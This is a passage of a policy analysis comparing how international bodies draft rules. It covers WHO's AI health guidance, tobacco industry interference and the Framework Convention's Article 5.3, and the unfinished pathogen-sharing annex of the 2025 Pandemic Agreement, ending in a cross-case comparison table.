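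Governments in WHO's European region seem to have been slow to act. Nearly two-thirds of the region's countries use AI in diagnosis, but only one in twelve has a strategy for governing it, according to *WHO warns Europe’s AI health governance gap is becoming irreversible* (Stanciuc, 2026). The second figure overstates the gap because many of these countries belong to the European Union, whose AI law covers much medical software even where a health ministry has no strategy.

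WHO's recent work has mostly been advice, partnerships and meetings. In March 2025 it named a centre at Delft University of Technology as its collaborating centre on the governance of AI for health. Jeroen van den Hoven, another of the 21 experts, is a professor there, so WHO's ties to its existing experts have become slightly closer. In September 2026 WHO published a report on the ethics review of health research that involves AI, with recommendations for researchers, ethics committees, regulators and funders. WHO (2026) says its own experts in research ethics, science and digital health developed the report.

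The focus group's successor, the Global Initiative on AI for Health, has existed since July 2023, with WIPO as a third partner. More than 700 participants from 41 countries attended its annual meeting in Hangzhou in September 2026, according to WebWire's *Advancing AI for health* (2026), a WHO press release. The meeting's stated aims were practical solutions, global standards and collaboration.

WHO (2026) also lists the guidelines it plans to write or update in 2026 and 2027, all of which go through the review committee or a comparable process. As of 4 September 2026, the list has dozens of titles, on subjects from malaria to loneliness, and none mentions AI. New graded advice on AI is most likely to appear in the second edition of the tuberculosis screening guidelines, which WHO expects to publish in the last quarter of 2027.

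## The WHO tobacco treaty and the exclusion of an industry

WHO requires outside experts to declare their interests before it appoints them, partly because of the tobacco industry. It introduced a declaration form in 2000, after an inquiry found that the industry had secretly paid an adviser on a WHO expert panel. In 2003 WHO's members adopted the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, the first time they had used their power to make treaties. Article 5.3 requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry they are regulating, a requirement no earlier treaty had included.

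### What the companies' files contained

Lawsuits in the United States during the 1990s forced tobacco companies to release millions of pages of internal documents. In 1999 WHO's Director-General, Gro Harlem Brundtland, received an internal report that the files held evidence of efforts to block health policy and cut funding for tobacco control. She asked four outsiders to investigate, led by Thomas Zeltner, the head of Switzerland's public health office.

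WHO's *Tobacco Company Strategies to Undermine Tobacco Control Activities* (2000) describes its research method. A staff of eight spent the first half of 2000 searching company websites and two document depositories, one in Minnesota and one in Guildford, England. They found more than 700 relevant documents and interviewed about a dozen people for help interpreting them.

In November 1988, executives of Philip Morris met in Boca Raton, Florida, and listed 26 threats to the company's business, with WHO's tobacco programme first. Much of their plan relied on organizations that looked independent. The International Tobacco Growers' Association, for example, claimed to speak for farmers, but tobacco companies funded it and directed its work. A British American Tobacco (BAT) document calls it a "front for our third world lobby activities at WHO".

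The case most relevant to expert panels concerned a group of fungicides used on tobacco. An industry research body paid Gaston Vettorazzi, a retired WHO pesticide official, nearly $100,000 over two years to review pesticides at WHO and to advise the joint panel that sets safe limits for them. Neither WHO nor the panel was told about the money. In 1993 the panel set a safe intake level for the chemical that these fungicides break down into, although the US Environmental Protection Agency had reached a different conclusion. The inquiry could not determine whether Vettorazzi had changed the result, because the panel had kept too few records of how it made its decision.

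The companies also worked to discredit a study of passive smoking by WHO's cancer research agency. The study estimated that living with a smoker raised a non-smoker's risk of lung cancer by 16%, with a margin of error from a 7% decrease to a 44% increase. The companies used the fact that this range included zero to persuade journalists around the world to report that the study had found no risk. The study's best estimate was an increase, though it was too small to be certain. The inquiry found no sign that the companies had altered the analysis.

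The inquiry has stronger evidence of what the companies intended than of what they achieved. Employees tend to exaggerate their successes when reporting to their bosses. A 1991 BAT document credited a consultant with persuading WHO's regional office for the Americas to drop tobacco from that year's priorities, but an official there disputed this, and the consultant denied working for the industry. Most of the files also predated 1995 and came from lawsuits about conduct in the United States. According to NNBW's *U.N. study denounces tobacco industry campaign against smoking curbs*, Philip Morris and BAT said the inquiry had misrepresented their past activities. The inquiry had no power to question the companies about the payments.

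### The hearings of October 2000

The World Health Assembly decided in 1996 to aim for a framework convention, a general treaty that governments can add to through more detailed protocols. Before the first negotiating session, WHO held two days of public hearings in Geneva. It received 514 written submissions and heard from 144 organizations, according to WHO (2000). An Associated Press report on the opening day, carried by News On 6 (2000), gives the number chosen to speak as 177, so some probably never did. Health-e News' *World grapples with tobacco control* (2000) reported 85 presentations on the first day, most in favour of a treaty.

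Tobacco companies also spoke. A Philip Morris vice-president accepted that smoking is addictive and causes disease, and backed a "sensible and meaningful" convention, as quoted in Health-e News' *Overwhelming call for global tobacco control*. Other companies argued that regulation should stay with national governments. On the same two days in 2000, a WHO scientific committee held its first meeting, and WHO, still seeking evidence from the industry, invited selected tobacco companies to tell it about changes to their products.

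More internal files, released later, explain some of the submissions. Weishaar, Collin and colleagues (2012), in *Global Health Governance and the Commercial Sector*, analysed 1,366 relevant documents. They found that Philip Morris publicly stressed common ground with WHO while looking for third parties who could oppose the treaty more aggressively. BAT's Russian branch drafted the Advertising Council of Russia's submission to the hearings, which anyone counting submissions would have recorded as the view of a separate industry.

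BAT also saw consultation as a way to gain time, hoping governments would ask for economic impact assessments and further rounds of comment. Weishaar and colleagues found no evidence that this worked particularly well.

Lobbying governments was more productive. A consultancy sorted governments for Philip Morris by their attitude to the treaty, from those leading the effort to those likely to veto or weaken it. The companies came to see Germany, Spain, Turkey and Russia as their most useful allies. *Analysis of a tobacco vector and its actions in china* reports that Japan's delegation at first consisted mainly of health officials, but by the sixth session had as many members from the finance ministry, which has influence over Japan Tobacco. No rule on public hearings would have prevented this, because governments choose their own delegates.

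### The evidence, and what governments weakened

By 2000 few governments doubted that smoking kills. Governments worried more about jobs and revenue, and tobacco companies focused on those fears. The most useful evidence against the companies came from economists. In *Curbing the Epidemic* (1999), the World Bank estimated that a 10% rise in price cuts demand for cigarettes by about 4% in rich countries and 8% in poorer ones.

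A higher tobacco tax usually brings in more money because demand falls by a smaller percentage than the price rises. Suppose a pack costs 100, of which 50 is tax, and the government adds 10 in tax. In a poorer country, sales might fall from 100 packs to 92, but tax revenue would rise from 5,000 to 5,520. Burci (2020), in *The WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, a history for the UN's law library, says that the World Bank's report validated WHO's approach. WHO's figures on the disease burden, published in 2002, countered another of the companies' arguments, that tobacco was a rich-country problem. IHME (2014), an American health statistics institute, says they documented disproportionate harm in poorer countries.

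The negotiations were difficult despite the evidence. About 170 states took part in six sessions between October 2000 and February 2003. According to Burci, the first four produced almost no agreed text, partly because health officials new to treaty-making refused to compromise, which allowed other delegations to propose weak alternatives. The chairman then wrote his own text, and delegates used it as the only basis for the last two sessions. The Assembly adopted the convention by consensus on 21 May 2003.

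| Subject | What supporters of a strong treaty wanted | What the convention contains |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | A total ban | A comprehensive ban, or restrictions where a country's constitution does not allow one |
| Trade | Health to take priority over economic interests | No such priority; governments may go beyond the treaty if they respect international law |
| Tax | Firm duties to use it against smoking | Advice to take health into account, with each state free to set its own taxes |
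| Liability | An international system for making companies pay | Cooperation and legal assistance between governments |

The article on tax is among the weakest, although some of the best evidence supported it. The World Bank had shown that taxes reduce smoking, but governments did not want a health treaty to constrain their finance ministries. Losing the clause on trade mattered less than its supporters had feared. Philip Morris challenged Uruguay's packaging rules under an investment treaty and lost in 2016, and in 2018 a World Trade Organization panel upheld Australia's plain packaging. Burci reports that in virtually all such cases the judges gave weight to the convention as a global consensus on what health requires.

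The convention took effect on 27 February 2005, after the fortieth ratification, and had 181 parties by January 2020. The United States signed in 2004 but has never ratified it.

### What exclusion requires

Article 5.3 is one sentence long and leaves each country to decide how to carry it out. In 2008 the parties adopted guidelines with 8 general recommendations and 34 specific ones. The guidelines start from the principle that the industry's interests and those of public health are in "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict". They recommend that officials meet the industry only when strictly necessary to regulate it, and in public where possible. They also recommend that officials refuse partnerships, voluntary codes that would replace law, and any offer to help draft legislation.

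Governments may still receive the industry's data. Article 10 of the convention requires them to make manufacturers disclose what their products contain and emit. Companies must therefore supply information when regulators ask for it, but they should have no say in the rules.

Article 5.3 binds governments, not WHO, which adopted its own rules in May 2016 after several years of negotiation. The *Framework of Engagement with Non-State Actors* covers companies, campaign groups, foundations and universities. Staff must check who owns and funds an organization and assess the risk before they work with it, and WHO publishes a register of the organizations it deals with. The framework excludes the tobacco and arms industries and anyone who works to further the tobacco industry's interests. For other industries that affect health, such as food and alcohol, it requires only particular caution.

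The final phrase of the tobacco rule is the hardest to apply. It plainly covers a lobbying group that a cigarette company pays, but it is less clear whether it covers a university where one department has taken a tobacco grant. WHO's staff have to decide how much weight to give one grant when judging the whole institution. A 2019 review by WHO's evaluation office found that the organization was not yet applying the framework consistently.

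### How well governments keep the industry out

Most governments have done little. Fooks, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *Controlling corporate influence in health policy making?*, checked 155 parties against 24 of the recommendations and found that they had carried out 16% of them. Only eight parties had carried out more than half. Many of the measures counted were general rules on conflicts of interest or political party funding, unrelated to tobacco. Rules written for Article 5.3 usually covered only the health ministry, so a company could lobby the finance or trade ministry, or have someone else lobby for it.

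The true figure is probably somewhat higher than 16%, because the study relied on documents, which record little about informal habits of refusing meetings, and only 15 of the 104 governments that the researchers emailed replied. *WHO FCTC as a Pioneering and Learning Instrument* is more positive, crediting the treaty with widespread awareness of Article 5.3 and compliance with it. The two accounts differ partly in what they measure. Two-thirds of the parties in the 2017 study reported having done something, which is a much easier standard to meet than a list of 24 recommendations.

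Campaigners regularly rank countries on tobacco industry interference. The *Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2025* (2025) from STOP, an industry watchdog, found that scores had worsened in 46 countries and improved in 34. The scorers are committed opponents of the industry, and they can count only contacts that become public, so a country with an active press may look worse than a secretive one. The Netherlands was among the best performers, according to BMJ's *2025 Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index* (2025). Some years earlier, a Dutch anti-smoking foundation had sued the state, claiming that officials routinely ignored Article 5.3, and the lawsuit may have helped.

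New Zealand fell sharply in the same ranking. In 2024 a new government repealed a law that would have banned the sale of cigarettes to anyone born from 2009 onwards. *Looking back and planning ahead*, a 2025 study, found that members of the governing parties regularly repeated industry arguments in defence of the repeal, "whether intentional or not". A politician can reach the same view without ever meeting a lobbyist, so the limits that Article 5.3 can place on meetings and gifts do not prevent a government from agreeing with the industry.

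None of these studies establishes whether exclusion reduces smoking. Countries that keep the companies at a distance also tend to tax cigarettes heavily and ban advertising, so the effect of exclusion is hard to isolate.

### E-cigarettes and heated tobacco

Excluding the industry was easiest to defend when it sold one product that everyone knew was deadly. E-cigarettes heat a liquid that usually contains nicotine, while heated tobacco products warm tobacco leaf without burning it. Both expose users to far fewer toxic chemicals than smoking does, so they could save lives if smokers switched completely. They could also create new addicts if teenagers took them up.

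Independent researchers have been able to study the first possibility for e-cigarettes. In 2019 Peter Hajek and colleagues reported a publicly funded trial of 886 people at English stop-smoking clinics. After a year, 18% of those given e-cigarettes had stopped smoking, against 10% of those given nicotine-replacement products such as patches and gum. But among those who had stopped, 80% of the e-cigarette group were still vaping, while 9% of the other group were still using nicotine replacement. Reviewers at Cochrane, a network that produces systematic reviews, have since rated the evidence that e-cigarettes help more people quit than nicotine replacement does as high certainty under GRADE, the method WHO uses.

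In December 2023, WHO urged governments to control e-cigarettes strictly and said that, as consumer products, they had not been shown to help people quit smoking across whole populations. That statement and the trial results can both be true, since a clinic's patients want to quit and get help, while a shop sells to anyone. Still, a health ministry that read only WHO's summary would have a poor idea of how strong the trial evidence is.

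The industry's evidence is harder to do without for heated tobacco. A 2022 Cochrane review found eleven randomized trials of safety, all funded by tobacco companies. They indicated that people who switched took in fewer toxic substances than people who kept smoking. No trial had tested whether the products help people quit. Without company research, regulators would have had almost no trials to use, but trusting it would have meant relying on firms with a record of distorting science.

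The US Food and Drug Administration took a middle course with IQOS, a heated tobacco device. It required Philip Morris to submit its studies and had its own scientists examine them. In 2020 it let the company tell customers that switching completely reduces their exposure to harmful chemicals, but refused a claim that it reduces the risk of disease. The United States is not a party to the convention, but a similar procedure would fit Article 5.3, because the company is legally required to supply data and the regulator alone makes the decision.

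Campaigners argue that anything looser would bring back the old tactics. During the treaty talks, the British group Action on Smoking and Health said in *Trust Us* that the companies' claims to have changed were meant to head off real change. In 2013 Zeltner was still saying that little had changed, according to Ngo's *Author Cites Persistent Tobacco Industry Attempts To Influence WHO*. STOP's *Government Efforts to Protect Policy from Tobacco Industry Interference Deteriorate* (November 2025) described companies offering policymakers paid trips to their facilities while lobbying for e-cigarettes, heated tobacco and nicotine pouches.

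Supporters of harm reduction answer that the convention's own definition of tobacco control includes harm reduction, and that the exclusion now covers ideas as well as companies. The sharpest dispute concerned a foundation that Philip Morris International launched in 2017 with a promise of about $1 billion over twelve years. Its head was Derek Yach, who had led WHO's tobacco work while the treaty was being developed. WHO refused to work with the foundation and told governments not to work with it either. The refusal was consistent with WHO's rules and with the inquiry's findings about front groups, but it also cut WHO off from some researchers who knew the new products well.

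The case for keeping tobacco companies out of drafting and private meetings seems strong to me, because the evidence of deception comes from their own files. It does not apply to scientists who take no industry money and think vaping helps smokers, and officials who treat that opinion as a sign of hidden funding will lose useful evidence. The boundary is also unclear among companies. The convention defines the tobacco industry as those who make, import or distribute tobacco products, so it covers BAT, which sells both tobacco and e-cigarettes, but not an independent maker of e-cigarette liquid.

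The parties took up the subject again at their eleventh conference, held in Geneva from 17 to 22 November 2025 (WHO, 2025). The agenda item on harm reduction called it a "narrative" of the tobacco industry, which made it awkward for delegations to defend the idea on its merits. The convention still has only one protocol, on illicit trade, and no binding international rules deal specifically with e-cigarettes. Britain has given them to smokers who want to quit, and India has banned their sale since 2019.

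## The WHO Pandemic Agreement and its unfinished annex

WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, the second time they had used their treaty-making power. Governments cannot sign it yet because it still lacks an annex on how countries will share dangerous viruses and bacteria and what they will receive in return. They have already missed one deadline for finishing the annex. Negotiators need the cooperation of vaccine companies because the bargain depends on vaccines those companies would supply, whereas the negotiators of the tobacco treaty could manage without the tobacco industry.

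### From the decision to the vote

Rich countries bought most of the early COVID-19 vaccines, and many poorer countries waited months for doses. *Integrating animal welfare into the WHO pandemic treaty* recounts that expert panels reviewing the response urged governments to accept binding commitments before the next pandemic. On 1 December 2021, a special session of the World Health Assembly set up a negotiating body open to every member, which had until May 2024 to finish.

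WHO's public hearings on 12 and 13 April 2022 were the second in its history, after the tobacco hearings of 2000, according to Health Policy Watch's *Historic Public Hearings on WHO Pandemic Instrument; Some Unhappiness with Process*. WHO's *Résultats de la première série d'audiences publiques* (2022) counts 123 oral statements. Civil society groups made 47 of them, universities and research institutes 25, scientific, medical and policy bodies 19, international organizations 17, the private sector 13 and philanthropic bodies 2.

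WHO accepted written submissions from anyone and received 36,294. Most proposed that governments adopt no instrument, a view that only a few speakers shared. Most submissions also asked for respect for human rights, such as informed consent and the right to choose one's own treatment. Neither group was a representative sample of world opinion, but the oral statements alone would not have shown how much hostility the treaty would meet.

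For a second round in September 2022, WHO asked for videos of up to 90 seconds. Its staff picked at random which ones to show, with some adjustment for gender and region, according to WHO's *Second round of public hearings*. Random selection protects staff from charges of favouritism, but it gives videos that present data no better chance of being shown. Meg Davis of the Geneva Graduate Institute had complained in April that nobody had told participants whether or how negotiators would use what they said.

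Some governments asked the Bureau, the officers running the talks, to keep their written contributions private from other governments. The Bureau agreed, but decided that the governments that asked could not read the others' contributions either (WHO (2022)).

The Bureau's first outline appeared in November 2022 and a full draft in February 2023. Four more official texts had appeared by April 2024, but delegates missed the May deadline and the Assembly gave them another year. They agreed on the final text at 01:57 on 16 April 2025, after more than 24 hours of talks.

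Slovakia then insisted on a committee vote on 19 May, in which 124 countries voted in favour, none voted against and 11 abstained (PAHO's *World Health Assembly adopts historic Pandemic Agreement* (2025)). Medicines Law & Policy's *World Health Assembly adopts the Pandemic Agreement* (2025) lists Egypt, Iran, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and Russia among the abstainers. The full Assembly adopted the text by consensus the next morning.

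### Why nobody can sign it

Under Article 31 of the text that WHO (2025) sent to the Assembly, the agreement opens for signature only after the Assembly has adopted the annex. The agreement takes effect thirty days after the sixtieth ratification. Under Article 12, all parts of the pathogen-sharing system must start at the same time, so no country has to hand over samples before the arrangements for vaccines are ready.

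By April 2025, governments had agreed on an outline of this system but not on its details. They left the details to an annex, which let them adopt a treaty that spring. The rule on signature prevented either side from keeping its gains and dropping the rest. A working group started on the annex in July 2025 and had until May 2026 to finish. On 1 May it asked for more time (WHO (2026)), and on 22 May the Assembly moved the deadline to May 2027.

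The tobacco treaty needed forty ratifications and reached that number about 18 months after its adoption. If the Assembly adopts the annex in May 2027 and governments ratify at the same speed, the Pandemic Agreement will take effect around the end of 2028, seven years after the decision to negotiate it. The Agreement needs sixty ratifications, so it may well take longer.

### A virus as a file

Scientists used to need a physical sample of a virus to make a vaccine against it. Now they can often start from its genetic sequence, the order of the chemical letters in its genes. The sequence of the COVID-19 virus has about 30,000 letters and fits in a small computer file. Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled the design of their vaccine on 13 January 2020, days after Chinese scientists posted the sequence online.

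A country can refuse to send its pathogen samples abroad. Indonesia did so with bird flu in 2007 because it expected that it could not afford the vaccines companies would make from the samples. The dispute led in 2011 to a WHO framework for pandemic influenza, under which companies that receive flu samples sign contracts promising WHO a share of their output in a pandemic. A genetic sequence is harder to withhold, because once somebody has published it, anyone can copy it and a laboratory can build genes from the file.

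Article 12 is meant to extend the influenza bargain to other diseases and to sequence data. Countries would quickly share samples and sequences of pathogens that could cause a pandemic. In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer would give WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of its production of vaccines, treatments and tests as it makes them. It would donate at least 10% of its production, and WHO could buy the rest of the 20% at affordable prices. WHO would distribute the products according to health risk and need.

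The 20% is only a target, and how much a company offers beyond the donation depends on its "nature and capacity". The agreement also leaves the definition of "participating manufacturer" to the annex. If the annex defines it as a company that chooses to sign, the 20% would not apply to companies that don't.

### What each side wants

Developing countries want the annex to bind the users of pathogens as firmly as the governments that share them. Writing for the South Centre, Munoz Tellez and Syam (2026) argue in *Towards an Operative Pathogen ABS System* that the annex cannot oblige governments to share while letting users choose whether to join. In December 2025, more than 80 states, mostly from the Africa Group and a cross-regional alliance called the Group for Equity, submitted draft standard contracts that would bind users as soon as they get access.

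The European Union and other industrialized countries oppose contracts that apply in full from the earliest stage of research. According to *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026), they argue that such contracts would slow research, burden small companies and drive users to sources outside the system. PABS stands for pathogen access and benefit-sharing. These states also want countries to report new pathogens quickly, so that nobody can withhold a discovery.

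Drug companies want immediate access to pathogens with few conditions. Their international federation told the 2022 hearings that any system should correct the "negative effects" of existing laws on access and benefit-sharing. As evidence, companies cite their experience with the Nagoya Protocol, a 2010 treaty under which a country can require an agreement before anyone uses its genetic resources (NUS Centre for International Law (2024)). Negotiating country by country does take time, but this evidence supports a single international system at least as well as it supports having none, because Article 12 would have governments stop applying national rules that duplicate or conflict with the new system once it is running.

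Civil society groups disagree about where to put the obligations. Third World Network, which works closely with developing countries, wants strong contracts at the point of access. Knowledge Ecology International (KEI), which campaigns on patents and access to medicines, thinks the obligations belong elsewhere.

By July 2026 the dispute between governments had become concrete enough to compare two designs.

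| Question | Africa Group's federated model | European Union's hybrid model |
|---|---|---|
| Where samples and data stay | With national and regional institutions, with no transfer to a central store | In existing laboratories and databases, under common rules |
| How a company gets access | It accepts the provider's data agreement and signs a benefit-sharing contract with WHO | By different routes, depending on the user and the purpose |
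| Priority | Control by the country of origin and early legal duties | Flexibility and wide participation |

Both designs include a network of laboratories coordinated by WHO, databases that WHO recognizes, and legally binding contracts. They also give each sample a permanent identifier that stays linked to any sequence made from it.

### Databases and laboratories in September 2026

When the working group met from 14 to 18 September, delegates tried to settle what happens after a laboratory finds a new pathogen. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), a report for Third World Network, describes rough agreement on four steps: the country identifies the pathogen and assesses its risk, WHO is notified, authorized institutions make the sample and sequence available, and both carry identifiers. Delegates did not agree on whether any of these steps would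 be legally required.

Many countries, especially developed ones, wanted notification within 24 hours of identification. Others replied that a laboratory might find a new virus in a remote animal population where it threatened nobody, and that a government should assess the risk first. A government could use a slow assessment to hide an outbreak, but a duty to report every new animal virus within a day would create the most work for the countries with the most wildlife, which often have the fewest laboratories.

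Countries also argued over the wording of the definition of a pathogen with pandemic potential. Most developed countries wanted the definition to cover pathogens "including" those on a list or meeting set criteria. Many developing countries wanted "comprised of", which would limit the system to those pathogens. According to Ramakrishnan, some developed countries sought access to pathogens that cause smaller outbreaks but would not promise medical products during those outbreaks. This account comes from an organization that sides with developing countries, though it also gives the other side's reasons for early notification.

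The databases are harder to agree on because there are working examples of both open access and required registration. GenBank, which the US government runs, lets anyone download sequences without registering. GISAID, which began with influenza, makes users register and accept terms. Scientists still shared millions of coronavirus sequences through it, which is decent evidence that registration need not stop fast sharing. However, GISAID's terms mainly protect the scientists who supply data, and nobody has tested whether companies would use a database as readily if registering also committed them to giving away vaccines.

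The Africa Group's plan to keep raw data with the provider is more demanding. Researchers who track a virus compare sequences from many countries at once, which is slower if each country holds its own. Providers would also struggle to keep control, since anyone who has seen a 30,000-letter sequence can copy it without the identifier. Early in an outbreak, patients in different countries often carry nearly identical viruses, so the sequence alone may not show whose sample it came from.

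After a year of arguing about systems that laboratories would have to run, delegates scheduled a session with laboratories in October. They also asked WHO's staff for discussion papers on the laboratory network and on recognizing databases, due by 25 September.

### Attaching the duty to sales

KEI's case rests on the claim that nobody can reliably track who used which pathogen or sequence. James Love, who wrote against WIPO's database draft in 1996, presented the case to negotiators in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (Love, 2026). He argues that a virus is everywhere in a pandemic, so a company can get it outside the WHO system and avoid the contract. Many countries have also signed separate agreements to share pathogens. Love adds that conditions on access make it harder to combine sequences with clinical or animal data. He also argues that an AI model trained on millions of sequences blends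 them in its parameters, so no one can prove which sequence led to a particular vaccine design.

KEI therefore wants each party to the agreement to require companies to show a binding contract with WHO on access to a product when they try to register or sell it. The requirement would cover only products for the pathogen in question and would apply whether or not the company had used the WHO system's data.

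The argument about AI defeats a rule under which a company owes something only if its product derives from a particular sequence, but not a rule under which everyone who accesses the database owes something. WHO could apply the second rule with only a list of users. Knowledge Ecology International accepts that this is possible. Its February statement, *IGWG 5* (2026), calls user registration essential if the system relies on contracts, and names direct enforcement by states as the alternative.

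But companies could also avoid a duty that applies only when they register with a database. Without registering, a company could license an AI model that another firm had trained on the data, or copy a sequence that somebody had reposted. Switzer, Eccleston-Turner and colleagues (2024) found a similar weakness in the March 2024 draft, which required only that users of sequence data be notified of the benefit-sharing terms. They asked who would track the data's use. Both 2026 models improve on this by including binding terms for users, but those terms bind only users who accept them.

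KEI's first argument, that companies can get the virus elsewhere, is the strongest. It applies most in a pandemic, when the 20% would be due. Pakistan, speaking for the Eastern Mediterranean region in November, answered that finding a sequence somewhere is not the same as having timely, lawful and traceable access to it. That is true in the first days of an outbreak, when one country may hold the only samples and a company that wants to be first has a reason to sign. The influenza framework benefits from a similar need because flu vaccine makers regularly require new strains, whereas the maker of a treatment for a rare virus may need only one sequence, once.

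A duty tied to sales has its own weakness, because a health minister would have to keep a working vaccine off the market during a pandemic if its maker had not signed with WHO. Few ministers would do that, and companies know it. The threat would be more credible if regulators required the contract when a company applied to begin trials, before anyone was waiting for the product. KEI concedes that governments could ignore the rule but argues that it would still add leverage if enough countries applied it and donors refused to buy from companies that had not signed. The United States, the largest market for medicines, would probably not take part, because it left WHO in January 2026.

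There is also a political problem, because developing countries would share first and then rely on European and Japanese regulators to make companies meet their obligations. Love attributes the opposition to countries that do not want to enforce the allocations or doubt that others will, a doubt that the experience of COVID-19 supports.

Even so, KEI's proposal answers the South Centre's objection better than the hybrid model does, since companies could not opt out without giving up markets. It also fits Article 12, because the annex could define a participating manufacturer as any company that sells in a member's market. The two methods could be combined, with contracts signed at access covering the companies that need regular supplies and a condition on sale covering those that stayed out.

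### Which clauses outsiders changed

Article 22 is the part of the agreement closest to what the public asked for in the 2022 hearings. Under it, nothing in the agreement can be read as giving WHO the power to order lockdowns, vaccination mandates or travel bans. Many written submissions had demanded respect for national sovereignty. Governments were hearing the same demand from voters and parliaments at home, so the hearings may have added little. The most common request, to have no treaty, was not met.

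Drug companies did better on patents than on benefit-sharing. The February 2023 draft committed governments to support "time-bound waivers" of intellectual property rights in a pandemic (de Beer and De Koker, 2024, *Negotiation of new international health law on intellectual property*). Twenty-four chief executives criticized that clause and the one on benefit-sharing, according to *Profits First, Health Second*. The adopted text drops the waiver commitment. In it, governments reaffirm their right to use the exceptions already in world trade rules, and agree to encourage patent holders to forgo royalties or charge reasonable ones. The text keeps benefit-sharing, including the fixed share of production.

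The influence of lobbying here is hard to judge, because the governments that resisted the waiver already shared the companies' view. In Canada, for example, industry representatives told a parliamentary committee that intellectual property was a "false problem", and a senior official blamed low vaccination rates on weak health systems and misinformation. Around 200 people from different sectors then attended a government forum in March 2023, where participants recommended patent waivers to speed up supply, but the government kept to its position in Geneva.

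De Beer and De Koker read the result as a trade in which poorer countries accepted weaker language on technology transfer in exchange for the pathogen-sharing system. If this reading is right, those countries have already made their concession and are still waiting for the system.

The agreement adopted part of what outside experts recommended. Soon after the talks began, an international group of specialists recommended placing conditions on the licensing of publicly funded research and making technology transfer compulsory. Article 9 requires governments to have policies on access terms in publicly funded research contracts, but lets them choose the terms. Technology transfer did not become compulsory, because delegates settled this last dispute in April 2025 by adding that any transfer must be "mutually agreed", as Dawn reported.

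No clause can yet be credited to the people who run laboratories and databases. They joined companies and academics in a session in February 2026 (HealthTimes' *WHO Member States Advance Key Annex to Pandemic Agreement* (2026)), but delegates were still arguing in September over the provisions that concern them. Governments had already decided in 2025 that the system must provide both traceability and open access to data, so database operators can advise on how to reconcile the two, but they were consulted too late to question whether both are achievable.

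Third World Network argues that the EU and other developed countries have had too much influence over the drafting of the annex. In *Bureau PABS Text Only Accommodates EU’s Unreasonable Demands, Promoting Biopiracy* (Shashikant and Ramakrishnan, 2026), it called the Bureau's draft of 9 March strikingly close to their positions. The Bureau writes the draft, so the charge is worth checking against each side's written proposals. But one of the Bureau's co-chairs was from Brazil, a member of the Group for Equity, and no state has to accept the draft. The stalemate since March shows that the Bureau cannot decide the outcome by controlling the text.

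### The November 2026 round

The working group met again from 2 to 13 November. France's global health ambassador, Anne-Claire Amprou, who had co-chaired the last stage of the main talks, returned as the nominee to co-chair the group with Brazil's Tovar da Silva Nunes. WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, told delegates that they did not need to design a perfect system for all time, according to *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026). Weeks earlier, the UN General Assembly had adopted a declaration calling for the talks to finish.

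Countries repeated old positions in their opening statements. Algeria, speaking for the Africa Group and three other countries, asked for a discussion of the federated model and warned against "access by design and benefit by convenience". Indonesia, speaking for the Group for Equity, said no country wanted its response to depend on charity.

Delegates left without finishing the annex. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reported progress and a renewed commitment to have the annex ready for the Assembly in May 2027. The Assembly could have adopted it in a special session as early as the end of 2026, but in July people close to the talks had already told Buder that this was unlikely.

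## The cases compared: submitters, evidence, time and capture

The pandemic talks drew more written submissions than the other seven cases together, and governments have still not finished them after five years. UNESCO's experts and governments finished their text on AI in two years. The table counts months from the decision to seek a text until its adoption, with two exceptions. The count for the 1996 treaties starts at the committees' first meeting, in November 1991. The counts for WHO's AI documents start at the experts' appointment and at the release of ChatGPT.

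| Case | Binding? | Who drafted | Who submitted | What counted most | Months to adoption | Months from adoption to force | Main capture risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WIPO internet treaties, 1996 | Yes | Committee chairman | 11 governments and the European Community, then two regional groups | Legal argument and bargaining | 61 | 62 and 65 | Copyright industries working through a few governments |
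| WIPO talks on AI, from 2019 | No rule yet | WIPO staff | About 250 submitters, including 23 governments | Objections to unproved claims | None after 86 | None | Private meetings of chosen experts |
| ITU limits on 5G, 2019 | Yes | Governments, from a task group's options | Governments, space agencies and equipment makers, with ten studies | Models of interference | 48 | 13 (62 in the United States) | Makers who alone held the antenna data |
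| ITU technical standards | No | Company engineers | Members only; totals not public | Engineering experience | About 24; New IP failed after 15 | None needed | A few companies that attend every meeting |
| UNESCO text on AI ethics, 2021 | No | 24 experts, then governments | About 1,800 people, then 48 governments | Existing principles and legal argument | 24 | None needed | Staff whose services the text recommends |
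| WHO guidance on AI, 2021 and 2024 | No | Consultant and expert group | Invited reviewers | Published studies and expert judgement | 21 and 14 | None needed | A small circle of experts |
| WHO tobacco convention, 2003 | Yes | Governments, then the chairman | 514 written submissions; 144 organizations at the hearings | Disease studies and estimates of how price affects smoking | 84 | 21 | Tobacco companies behind other groups |
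| WHO Pandemic Agreement, 2025 | Yes, once in force | Bureau and governments | 36,294 written submissions; 123 oral statements | Experience of COVID-19, and bargaining | 42 | Not yet open for signature | Drug companies and the governments that host them |

The eight cases are not a random sample, so they can show that something happens but not how often. They also leave out subjects that governments kept off the agenda. In 2020 Thailand and six other countries asked WHO's Executive Board for a working group on a binding alcohol agreement. According to Leung and Casswell (2021), in *Management of Conflicts of Interest in WHO's Consultative Processes on Global Alcohol*, the request failed after the United States, Australia, New Zealand and other rich countries opposed it. Submissions to WHO's alcohol consultations therefore had no draft treaty to influence.

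Larger samples correct some of this. In *Explaining the Transnational Design of International Organizations*, Tallberg, Sommerer and colleagues (2014) drew a random sample of 50 organizations, balanced by subject and region, from a list of 182. They coded the formal rules on outside access in 298 of these organizations' councils, committees and secretariats between 1950 and 2010. Access grew quickly after 1990, but 86 of the bodies were still completely closed in 2010, and those that make decisions were the least open throughout. Organizations mostly opened up where they needed outsiders' knowledge or services and where more of their members were democracies. They opened up less where governments were concerned about sovereignty. A general belief that the public ought to take part explained less than earlier research had supposed.

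### Who submits, and whether the text changes

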